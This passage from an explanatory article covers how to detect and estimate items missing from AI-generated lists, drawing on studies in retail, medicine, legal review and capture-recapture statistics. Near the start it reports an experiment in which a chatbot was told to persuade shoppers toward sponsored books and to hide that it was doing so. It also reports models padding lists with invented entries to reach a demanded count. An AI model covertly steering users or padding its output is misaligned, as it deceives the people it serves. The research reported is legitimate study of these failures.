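| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
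|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. What the chatbot wrote about the books had a much larger effect. Only 22.3% of the people in the third row reported noticing any bias, although most of those who did could identify a promoted book. The warning and labels increased awareness but did not significantly reduce the number of people who took a sponsored book.

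Salvi and colleagues tested promotion, so their percentages don't measure the effect of leaving a book out. But if most people don't notice when a chatbot pushes a book that is on the screen, they are unlikely to notice when it leaves one out.

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, customers also viewed fewer products before clicking or buying when an AI system had refined their search queries. They bought more, which suggests that the system found them better matches. A shorter search isn't a sign of a worse decision if the first few results are good. But such data don't show whether a better product was missing from the results when a shopper stopped early.

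An earlier experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), gives some idea of how an AI's mistakes affect decisions. People using an AI search tool ran fewer queries than people using ordinary search, and they decided about as accurately when the tool was right. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Highlighting words according to the model's confidence helped them spot the errors, but highlighting can't mark an item that is missing.

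### Purchasing agents

Some people now also let an AI agent choose from the list, so anything one system omits is unavailable to the other. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57. An agent with such strong preferences will usually buy the highest-rated product on the list. If the list omits the highest-rated product available, the agent will very probably buy the next one just as readily.

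A longer list doesn't necessarily fix this. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the agents made purchases that were worth less to their customers. GPT-4o had the smallest drop, at 4.3%. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they were shown, in effect shortening the list themselves, and they tended to accept early offers. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more widely.

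### Doctors and incomplete lists of diagnoses

The closest test of an AI list that lacks the right answer comes from medicine. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2021 in which doctors read short descriptions of patients and gave their diagnoses. The 22 doctors each read 16 cases and could name up to three diagnoses per case (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*). For half of the answers, the doctors also had a list of possible diagnoses that an AI system had drawn up from what the patient had entered beforehand. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases.

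| | Correct with the list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the list had the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Cases where it did not | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list seems to have helped when it included the correct diagnosis and hurt when it didn't, leaving almost no difference overall. But neither effect was statistically significant. The 8-point loss in the second row is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6. The cases in that row were also harder, since even doctors without the list got only 38.6% of them right. Comparing the two rows would therefore exaggerate the harm done by a missing diagnosis, so the fair comparison is between the two columns.

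Evidence from hospital practice doesn't show the same harm. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined a similar AI system, whose ten-item lists contained the correct diagnosis only half the time. Doctors made errors twice as often when the correct diagnosis was on the list as when it was missing, though this difference could be due to chance. Unlike the doctors in the trial, those in the hospital could question and examine the patient, so they could reach a diagnosis the AI hadn't suggested.

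AI support can reduce some omissions by doctors without affecting others. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study at clinics run by Penda, doctors left relevant physical examinations out of the record in 45.2% of cases without AI support and 34.3% with it. The share of cases missing a relevant additional diagnosis hardly changed (26.7% without support and 27.0% with it). This may be because a missing examination leaves a known part of the record empty, while nothing in the record shows how many diagnoses there should be.

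Doctors who review AI drafts catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of systems that write clinical notes from recorded conversations, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made by speech recognition. It also concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

These studies leave much of the older research untested with AI. The trial with diagnosis lists comes closest to the silent-aid experiment, but it is small and used a system from before modern chatbots. Salvi and colleagues varied what a chatbot promoted, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomised the positions, labels, prices and ratings of eight products, but neither study removed a good option to see what the buyer would do instead. To test the fault-tree result directly, researchers could give people an AI-written list of causes with some removed and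 ask how much they thought was missing. They could also measure whether people check the list by borrowing the design of *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which gave participants a chatbot and a web-search button and let them use whichever they liked.

### The cost of a missing item

How much a missing item costs depends on what would have taken its place. Suppose a buyer always takes the top item of a ten-item ranking, and the true best item is missing with probability 0.1. If the rest of the ranking is in the right order, the buyer gets the second-best item whenever the best is missing. Write *v*₁ and *v*₂ for what the two are worth to the buyer after paying for them. Then

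expected loss = 0.1 × (*v*₁ − *v*₂).

If the best item has a 0.1 probability of being missing and is worth £40 more than the second best, the expected loss is £4. If it is worth £400 more, the expected loss is £40. The buyer should spend no more than the expected loss, in money or time, on a check that is certain to restore the best item. To avoid an expected loss of £4, a few minutes of searching may be reasonable, but an afternoon isn't. The expected loss also rises in proportion to the probability, so if the best item is obscure and has a 0.3 probability of being missing, the £4 becomes £12.

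The second-best item may be missing too. Suppose it is worth £100 more than the third, and each of the top two is missing with probability 0.1. If the omissions are independent, both are missing 1% of the time. This adds 0.01 × £100 = £1 to the expected loss, bringing it to £5 (ignoring the tiny chance that all three are missing). But if the model gets both items from the same web page and omits both whenever it fails to read that page, the buyer ends up with the third item 10% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.1 × £140 = £14, nearly three times as much, although each item is missing as often as before.

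Besides choosing the best item, users draw other conclusions from a list, and one omission can affect each conclusion differently. For example, a small charity might ask for the ten leading accounting packages, and the model might omit the third, which costs £58 a month and is the only one that works offline. The other nine cost £28 a month on average.

| Conclusion | All ten packages | Third package missing |
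|---|---|---|
| Best package | 1 | 1 |
| Top five, invited to give a demonstration | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Average monthly price | £31 | £28 |
| Packages that work offline | one | none |

If the third package is missing from the ranking, a buyer who takes the top package loses nothing. The charity that invites five firms sees the sixth instead of the third, and is worse off only if it would have chosen the third after the demonstrations. An omission from the bottom half would not have changed the invitations, so if one of the ten packages is missing at random, the top five is wrong half of the time.

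The average falls because the missing package was unusually expensive. Dropping an item with value *x* from *n* items with mean *m* changes the mean by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1), which here is (31 − 58)/9, or −£3. Dropping a package that cost £31 would not have changed the average. Omissions have little effect on an average if the missing items are typical and the list is long, but models tend to omit obscure members, which may not be typical.

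The most fragile claims are that none of the packages works offline, that all of them have some feature, or that a certain one is the cheapest, because a single missing package could make any of these false. The claim that at least three of them cost less than £30 stays true whatever the list lacks, because adding a package doesn't change the price of those three. A reader can use an incomplete list to show that something exists, but needs a complete one to conclude that it doesn't. Negative claims may fail more often than random omissions would suggest, since a little-known specialist product might offer an unusual feature.

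Leaving an item out of a list does little harm when the list includes close substitutes. If ten petrol stations on a driver's route charge within a penny a litre of one another, leaving out the cheapest costs the driver well under a pound on a full tank. The omission is still an error, and it lowers recall just as much as it would if prices varied widely.

In a safety check, looking for the other items doesn't make up for a missing one. Suppose an engineer asks for a list of every fault to look for before restarting a machine, and there are ten possible faults. Each is present with probability 0.01, the list omits each with probability 0.1, and each fault that is present but not on the list costs £50,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £500. The buyer with the ten-item ranking lost only the difference in value between two items, and only if the best one was missing, but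 the engineer risks the full cost of a fault with every omission.

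## Checking a list against outside sources

A user can't find omissions by rereading a model's list and needs to compare it with names from another source. An official list is best. Without one, the user can still find gaps by checking for a few known members or comparing the model's list with a longer list of candidates.

Suppose a user asks for the top ten universities in QS's 2021 arts and humanities ranking. The model answers with Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge, UC Berkeley, Yale, Stanford, Princeton, UCLA, "University of California, Los Angeles" and Edinburgh. This example answer is made up, but the ranking is real, and the user can check the answer against it.

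### Comparing the list with an official source

The user should first write down the exact rule for what belongs on the list and the date it applies to, because a correct list can look wrong when compared with a source that uses a different rule. For example, six of the top ten universities in QS's 2021 arts and humanities ranking were outside the top ten in its 2021 world ranking.

People can disagree about how many items even a short text contains. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, built reference lists of items such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report, using 558 documents that other researchers had already annotated. After writing and applying rules for ambiguous cases, such as a request phrased twice, they counted a different number of items than the original annotators had in 135 of the documents.

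The next step is to find the source closest to whoever decides what belongs on the list, such as a regulator's register, an election office's list of candidates or the ranking's own website. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,183 reference lists this way. It took the 88 constellations from the International Astronomical Union, for example, and used Wikipedia only where a list was stable and well cited.

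Second-hand summaries are riskier, even when experts write them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones.

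The user also needs the whole source. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue. It received 100 items, mistook them for the full catalogue, and concluded that no product qualified. A person could make the same mistake with a web table that shows only its first 25 rows.

Comparing totals takes seconds, so it should come before comparing names. If the list is shorter than the source's, something is missing. Equal totals prove little, though. The model's top ten has ten entries but is still wrong.

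Telling a model how many items to find can make it pad the list if the number is too high. When Barali and Paudel gave eight open models a minimum higher than the number of items in the document, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. One model, asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, added another sentence from the email and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Sending short lists back with an error message made padding much more common. For one model, it rose from 10% to 69% of lists. A minimum had no such effect when the document contained enough items, so a correct count may do no harm, but a count from the wrong year's register could cause padding.

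The user should then look up each name from the answer in the source to find items that don't belong, and each name from the source in the answer to find items that are missing.

| University | Place in the answer | QS rank |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 1 | 1 |
| Harvard | 2 | 2 |
| Cambridge | 3 | 3 |
| Berkeley | 4 | 4 (tied) |
| Yale | 5 | 4 (tied) |
| Stanford | 6 | 6 |
| New York University | absent | 7 |
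| Princeton | 7 | 8 |
| UCLA | 8 and 9 | 9 |
| Columbia | absent | 10 |
| Edinburgh | 10 | outside the top ten |

The answer omits New York University and Columbia, so its recall is 0.8. The totals matched only because the answer lists UCLA twice and wrongly includes Edinburgh.

Comparing long lists with a spreadsheet or a short program is safer than having a model read them. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 models, even with reasoning, often made errors when counting back from the end of a 20-letter sequence. In *SciTrek* (2025), a test with questions about large collections of scientific articles, OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 of 63.8% but gave exactly the right answer only 46.5% of the time. The gap between the two scores was widest for questions whose answers were lists.

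A program treats "UCLA" and "University of California, Los Angeles" as different universities. Zhang, Meng and colleagues handled variant names by applying fixed matching rules first and asking a model only about the remaining names. A user can similarly standardise capitals, punctuation and common abbreviations, then check the names that still don't match.

Some leftover names need context to be matched. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) found that a model asked whether two names mean the same thing tends to answer "no" unless they are nearly identical. The model did better when asked whether both names referred to the same component in a particular document. For universities, a city or web address from the official table would provide such context and stop a loose match from merging Berkeley with UCLA.

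Finally, the user should look into every remaining difference before changing the list. An absent name may be an omission, or it may come from a different edition, a merger or an error in the source. Here, the QS table resolves every difference. The user adds New York University at seventh, moves Princeton and UCLA down one place each, puts Columbia tenth, and removes Edinburgh and the duplicate.

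### The known-member test

A user who can't find a complete source can still take a few items from a source the model wasn't given and check whether they are on the list. If an item meets the membership rule but is missing, the list is incomplete. Even if all the items appear, the list may still have large gaps.

If a list omits a share *m* of a large set and the user checks it for *k* randomly chosen members of that set, the probability of finding all of them is (1 − *m*)ᵏ. With 20% missing and five members checked, the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

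| Share missing | All of 5 probes appear | All of 14 | All of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 49% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 23% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |

If five random probes all appear in the model's list, up to 45% of members could still be missing at the usual 95% confidence level. Even after 30 successful probes, almost 10% could be missing. Probes are slightly more likely to catch an omission in a small set, because the user doesn't pick the same member twice. The model's answer lacks two of the QS top ten, and five random probes would miss both 22% of the time. With a set that small, it is easier to check every member.

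Most people would pick probes from memory, which weakens the test. They would tend to think of famous members, which models also recall more reliably, as Calderon and colleagues found for facts in general. Someone who tried Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge, Yale and Stanford would find all five. Suppose a set has 20 famous members, each with a 99% chance of being listed, and 80 obscure ones, each with a 75% chance. On average, about 20% of the set would be missing, but five famous probes would all appear 95% of the time. Five random probes would all appear about 32% of the time, and five obscure ones 24%.

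Checking for obscure items is the best way to expose a gap in a list, but it makes the gap look larger than it is. To estimate the share of items missing, the user needs to check for a random sample, such as items from randomly chosen pages of a directory. The directory shouldn't be one that the model used, because the items in it would be more likely to appear on the list than items it leaves out.

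Chen and colleagues applied a similar check to automated tests that models had written for programming problems. They ran each set of tests on one solution known to be correct and discarded the set if it rejected that solution. For four Qwen2.5 models, the original sets rejected 58% to 81% of correct solutions. The sets that passed the check rejected about 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of sets passed.

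One probe was so effective because a faulty set of tests usually rejected nearly every correct program. Omissions from a list are often more scattered, so one probe is less informative. In the same experiment, a quarter of the surviving sets for Mistral-7B accepted every program, right or wrong. Similarly, a list padded with every possible name would pass any check for known members, so the user also needs to check whether some of the listed entries belong.

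A failed probe can also help repair the list. Chen and colleagues corrected faulty tests by running the known solution and copying its outputs, which raised the usable share of one model's sets from 21% to 69%. In a list, whatever caused one omission may have caused others. If the list of clinics near Fresno lacks one in Madera, the user should search the other towns too, instead of adding only that clinic.

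### Judging candidates one at a time

Models can often identify members of a list that they leave out when writing it, so a user can check for missing items by supplying the candidates. Suppose the user can't open the QS table but has a directory of 60 large universities. The user can ask about each in turn: "Was this university in the top ten of QS's 2021 arts and humanities ranking?" The model doesn't have to generate the names New York University or Columbia, because the directory includes them.

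Asking about each candidate separately is safest, at least with weaker models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, these models did much worse when they marked every word on one form. Current reasoning models may handle a short batch just as well, but the user should still check that every candidate received an answer.

Fox and colleagues tested a version of this method on medical notes. They removed one fact from each of 293 notes and asked a model to compare each note with the consultation transcript. When they asked for an overall judgement, the best design with a tolerable number of false alarms flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. They then had the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. This flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with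 the same instructions and more room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

A physician coauthor reviewed ten notes on which the item-by-item check and an overall judgement had disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced each verdict, the physician agreed with the item-by-item check every time. But even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. An official list of candidates might improve on this, since the model wouldn't have to compile its own.

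Some of the missed facts appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, a model could mention Columbia in its introduction but leave it out of the numbered list, so the user should compare candidates with the list alone.

A long list of candidates can also produce false alarms. In another test by Fox and colleagues, a simple version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note records that much. So the membership rule has to specify which absences matter.

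A low rate of false acceptances can also produce many errors. Suppose a register has 1,000 firms, of which 20 qualify, and the model accepts 95% of the qualifying firms and 2% of the others. It will accept 19 firms correctly and about 20 wrongly. A "yes" from the model is therefore a reason to look the firm up before adding it.

### Asking the model what is missing

The easiest follow-up is to ask the model, "What is missing from this list?" The answer may include useful names, but models also suggest additions to complete lists. On Chen and colleagues' synonym lists, GPT-5.1 restored 57% of the deleted words but proposed additions, some of them perhaps valid, to 84% of the complete lists. Each suggestion therefore needs checking.

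Quizzing a model about a subject can't replace checking its list against outside sources. Zhang, Meng and colleagues asked open models to list the members of a set and then answer reasoning questions that depended on that set. They found almost no correlation between how well the models listed a set and how often the models answered the questions correctly.

Models also have more trouble identifying a missing item when the list is long. *Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2024) measured this by removing one item from a set, shuffling the rest and asking models to name the missing one. For example, if the list is 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4, the answer is 2. The tests used lists of numbers and lists of films that a real person had watched. A model could reasonably suggest a film other than the one removed, but suggesting a film already on the list was always a mistake.

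The leading models of mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began repeating items from the list when it reached around 100 entries. Most handled the number task fairly well below 128 items, but beyond 256, accuracy fell and repetition rose sharply in all of them. Sileo suggests that this happens because a model has to compare each possible answer with every item in the list at once, and calls the failure "attention overflow". Extra training on number lists helped one small model with similar lists, but not with longer ones or other subjects.

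The same model did much better when asked whether a particular item was in the list. It was right about 75% of the time on lists of fewer than 1,024 numbers. That is better than guessing but far worse than a spreadsheet search, which would find every exact match.

The threshold of 100 items is probably out of date for the strongest models, but nobody seems to have retested it directly. The December 2025 version of Sileo (2025) still covers models from mid-2024. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) tested GPT-5, with little reasoning, on a set of tasks that included a missing-item task, and describes all the tasks as challenging. *SciTrek* found that every model it tested did worse as the input grew, although reasoning models did much better than others. The weakness therefore seems to have lessened but not disappeared, at least in the models of 2025.

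A user can test a model by pasting in the numbers from 1 to 300 in random order with one left out and asking for the missing number. For real lists, a program can remove repeated suggestions before anyone reads them. Asking again until enough new names appear also works, but it takes more requests as the share of repeats rises.

### Extracting every item from one document

Checking is easier when a single document contains the whole set, such as a contract that lists every obligation or a patent that describes every sensor in a machine. Chen and Fleming designed EVE (Extraction–Validation–Enumerate) for this case. EVE prompts the model for the complete list several times, with different wording each time, and a program merges the answers. The model then checks each candidate against the document, with several questions and a majority vote, and merges different names for the same thing.

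EVE was tested on 100 patents with four models from 2025 or earlier. The models were asked for components such as sensors and actuators (parts that move or change something).

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 65.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Two prompts, merged | 87.8% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Four prompts, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Four prompts, then four validation questions | 81.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

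The second prompt helped most. If omissions had been independent, two prompts would have found about 88% of the components, which is almost exactly what they found. Four would have found almost 99%, but they found only 92.1%, so some components were hard to find with any of the prompts.

Validation more than quadrupled EVE's precision but lowered its recall by about 11 points. Someone who needs to miss as few components as possible might keep the unvalidated list and check it by hand. Much of that work would be merging different names for the same part, because Chen and Fleming attribute the low precision mainly to duplicates. For example, "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" might both refer to the same part.

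The last stage, enumeration, uses a program to combine the components into every possible unsafe action. If each component can fail in four ways, and a failure can pass from a sensor through a controller to an actuator, the number of cases is

4 × (*A* + *C* × *A* + *S* × *C* × *A*),

where *S*, *C* and *A* are the numbers of sensors, controllers and actuators. Three sensors, one controller and three actuators give 60 cases. Models asked to write out the cases directly produced about four per patent, compared with about 111 for the program.

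The program won't omit a combination of the components it is given, but it can't include a component that the model missed. In the 60-case example, missing one sensor removes 12 cases, missing one actuator removes 20, and missing the only controller removes 48. Checking should therefore focus on the short list of components before the program expands it.

### How professionals check for what they missed

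Lawyers and medical researchers had to find nearly every relevant document in large collections long before chatbots existed. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes a research competition on methods for bringing recall, the share of relevant documents found, as close to 100% as practicable. The competition's main applications included legal disclosure and systematic reviews.

A systematic review tries to gather every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Before relying on a database search, reviewers commonly check whether it retrieves studies they already know to be relevant, for example from an earlier review. This is a known-member test. If the search finds 18 of 20 known studies, the reviewers read the other two to see why it missed them. Perhaps both use the words "heart attack" and the search looked only for "myocardial infarction".

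After adding the missing term, the reviewers need different studies to test the new search, because they adjusted it to find the first 20. The known studies may also be unusually famous or well indexed, so finding 90% of them doesn't mean the search finds 90% of all relevant studies.

In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document in its files. Reviewers select the documents that seem relevant and discard the rest. To check for omissions, they can read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates this proportion from the sample.

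Suppose reviewers find 8,000 relevant documents among 100,000 and discard the other 92,000. They read 2,400 of the discarded documents at random and find that 24 are relevant:

- estimated elusion = 24 / 2,400 = 1%;
- estimated missed documents = 1% × 92,000 = 920;
- estimated recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 920) = about 90%.

Allowing for chance in the sample, recall could plausibly be from about 85% to 93%. If the sample had included only 385 documents, four of them relevant, the estimate would be almost the same, but the range would be about 77% to 97%.

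These two sample sizes are common in legal work. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that they correspond to margins of error of 2 and 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Those margins apply when about half of the documents are relevant. At an elusion of 1%, a sample of 2,400 has a margin of about 0.4 points, which is still nearly 370 of 92,000 documents.

Low elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) doesn't guarantee high recall. If reviewers find 800 relevant documents and discard 99,200 documents, an elusion of 1% means that they missed 992 relevant ones. Their recall is about 45%, even though 99% of the discarded documents are irrelevant. A report that gives only the elusion omits the share of relevant documents that the reviewers found, which is what readers most need to know.

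*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* notes that recall has the same meaning whether people, keywords or software made the selection, so the test also works on an AI's list if the items it left out can be sampled. Suppose an agent picks 40 firms, all correctly, from a register of 1,040. The user checks 100 of the other 1,000 at random and finds two that qualify. This gives an estimate of about 20 missing firms and a recall of about 67%. The user now knows that the list is incomplete, but with only two firms found, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 95%. The test also can't count firms that are missing from the register.

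### Incomplete sources and the cost of checking

Official sources can be out of date, too narrow or wrong. A register may not yet include a firm that opened last week, and a trade association may list only its paying members. Suppose a full set has 100 items and the source includes 90 of them. If a model's list contains 81 of those 90 and two of the other ten, its recall is 90% measured against the source but 83% measured against the full set.

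A name that appears only in the model's list might be correct. When Barali and Paudel examined 400 entries that models had extracted from documents, they found five real items missing from their own carefully checked reference lists. Before deleting such a name, the user should look for direct evidence, such as a licence or an entry on a government website.

A second source helps if it was compiled independently. The user can check the names that appear in only one of the two lists, and can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many items both lack. Some differences reflect a dispute about what belongs on the list. Zhang, Meng and colleagues left out topics such as territorial claims for this reason. A user who needs a list of countries can't avoid the dispute, but can choose a rule, such as membership of the United Nations, and state it at the top of the list.

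Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it prevents. The better of Fox and colleagues' methods caught 37% of omissions. For the buyer in the earlier example of an obscure best item, whose expected loss was £12, a check that caught the same share would save about £4.40 on average, which isn't worth half an hour of the buyer's time. Sampling 100 firms from a register at three minutes each takes five hours, which is far too long for choosing a caterer but reasonable for finding every customer who bought a dangerous part.

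When a complete official list is easy to open, it is often easiest to start with its names instead of the model's. For example, a user who has the QS table can give the model the top ten names and ask it to add details the table lacks, such as fees or application deadlines. A program can then check that all ten names are still there.

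## Estimating how many items are missing when no full list exists

Many categories, such as a city's independent bookshops, have no official list, so a user can't look up how many items a model left out. Models also judge the completeness of their own answers poorly. The user can still estimate the number missing by comparing lists from different sources and counting the names they share.

Biologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. Marked fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so they probably make up about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. She marked 100, so the lake holds about 400.

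### The overlap between two lists

A name on the first list works like a mark on a fish. Suppose a model names 40 real bookshops in a city, and a local guidebook names 36, including 30 of the model's 40, or 75%. If the guidebook is just as likely to include a shop that the model missed, its 36 shops are about 75% of all the bookshops in the city, which puts the total at about 48. The two lists together name 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 shops, so about two are missing from both.

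In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ correct items, *m* of them shared, and the full set has *N* members, then

*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces this formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. In 1951 Chapman corrected it for small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. For the bookshops, this gives an estimate of 47.9. Allowing for chance, the total could plausibly be between 46 and about 51.

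A small overlap makes the estimate very unstable. If two lists of ten share one item, the simple formula gives a total of 100, but if they share two, it gives 50.

Statisticians also use the method on lists of people, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) does for deaths in the Gaza conflict. For bookshops, the set of shops has to stay the same from one list to the next, so a guidebook from 2019 won't do if many have opened or closed since. Both lists have to use the same definition of an independent bookshop, every entry has to be correct, and the user has to recognise when two names mean the same shop. The hardest assumption to meet is that being on one list doesn't change a shop's chance of being on the other.

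### Items that appear only once

With more than two lists, most of the information about missing items comes from the items that appear on only one or two of them. The idea comes from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), Good was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they needed to estimate how often rare pieces of language would turn up in coded messages. In modern terms, the chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred only once (*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, 2026).

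Suppose a user collects five lists of bookshops that together name 46 shops. Eight shops appear on only one list and four on exactly two. Removing one list at random would reduce the total by 8/5 = 1.6 shops on average. A sixth list of the same kind should therefore add about that many new shops, or slightly fewer.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes a famous use of the same information. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

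To estimate the whole total, a user can apply Chao2, an estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao. The related Chao1 treats each observation as a single item, while Chao2 suits observations that each contain several, as *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains, so it is the natural choice for lists. If *n* lists name *S* different items, with *Q*₁ of them on exactly one list and *Q*₂ on exactly two, then

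estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

For the five lists, this is 46 + (4/5) × 64/8 = 52.4, so about six shops are missing.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each of the *N* shops has the same probability *p* of being on any one list. On average:

- *N*(1 − *p*)ⁿ shops are on no list;
- *Nnp*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ are on exactly one;
- *N*(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)*p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻² are on exactly two.

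Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives *N*(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *n*/(*n* − 1). Multiplying by (*n* − 1)/*n* leaves the first expression, the number of shops on no list, so the user doesn't need to know *p*. If some shops are more likely to appear than others, the formula gives too low a number on average, so Chao2 estimates a minimum.

### Lists from one model miss the same items

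Now suppose that the lists of 40 and 36 both came from the same model, and that the city really has 60 bookshops, 12 of which the model never learned. Both lists can include only the other 48. They share 30 shops, so the estimate is again 48. The user concludes that two shops are missing and that the combined list is 96% complete, when in fact 14 are missing and the list is 77% complete. Further lists from the same model would only confirm the estimate of 48.

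The estimate also comes out too low if a model tends to list the same shops first each time and then stop. If the two lists shared 35 shops instead of 30, the formula would give 41, the number of different shops they name between them, so the estimate would be that none are missing. When Chen and colleagues merged answers from one model, the merged list still left out many correct members.

Differences in fame lower the estimate even when two lists are otherwise independent. Suppose a set has 20 famous members, each with a 95% chance of being on any list, and 80 obscure ones, each with a 20% chance. The table shows the average counts.

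| Members | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 19 | 18.05 | 20 |
| Obscure | 80 | 16 | 3.2 | 80 |
| All, in one calculation | 100 | 35 | 21.25 | 58 |

A single estimate for all the members is too low by more than 40, but estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the right total. A user can't usually sort bookshops by fame, but can ask for them by district or speciality and make a separate estimate for each. This helps to the extent that the shops within each group are about equally easy to find, as long as the overlaps don't become too small.

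Switching to a different model helps only partly, because models share training text and often fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Both studies measured wrong answers, but gaps in the same training text would also cause models to omit the same items.

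Lists of brands provide more direct evidence. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) put 50 buying questions, such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?", to six models 15 times each. For the median question, the six models together named 38.5 organisations, 15 of which came from only one model. The best model typically covered 83.1% of the combined list. The other models therefore added names that the best one had not produced in 15 repetitions, although longer answers may explain some of the difference.

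A list made by people may add items that every model misses. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, by people and by models, to pick out the relevant records for a research review. Seven of the 316 eligible records were each found by only one attempt, always a human one. The study couldn't count eligible records that every attempt missed, because it only confirmed eligibility for records that at least one attempt had picked out.

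Changing the language or the source can help for the same reason. A search in Polish may find pages about Kraków's bookshops that an English search misses, and a publisher's list of stockists may include shops that no travel website mentions. Changing only the search tool may not be enough. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines, but they treated the result as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages.

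The most independent second list comes from a random sample. The user could pick some of the city's streets at random and walk along them. A little-known shop is as likely to be on a chosen street as a famous one. If they find 12 bookshops and nine are on the combined list, that list has about 75% of the city's shops, though the margin of error is wide with only 12.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. If one list concentrates on second-hand shops and the other on new books, few names will match, however complete the lists are. Asking a model for "more bookshops" in the same conversation also reduces the overlap, because the model tends to leave out names it has already given. This is a good way to get extra names, but for an estimate each list has to come from a fresh conversation.

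### Removing the wrong items first

Wrong items raise the estimate, because a made-up shop on one list is unlikely to appear on another. Ecologists have the same problem when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two, because the second, "ghost" animal is counted but never caught again.

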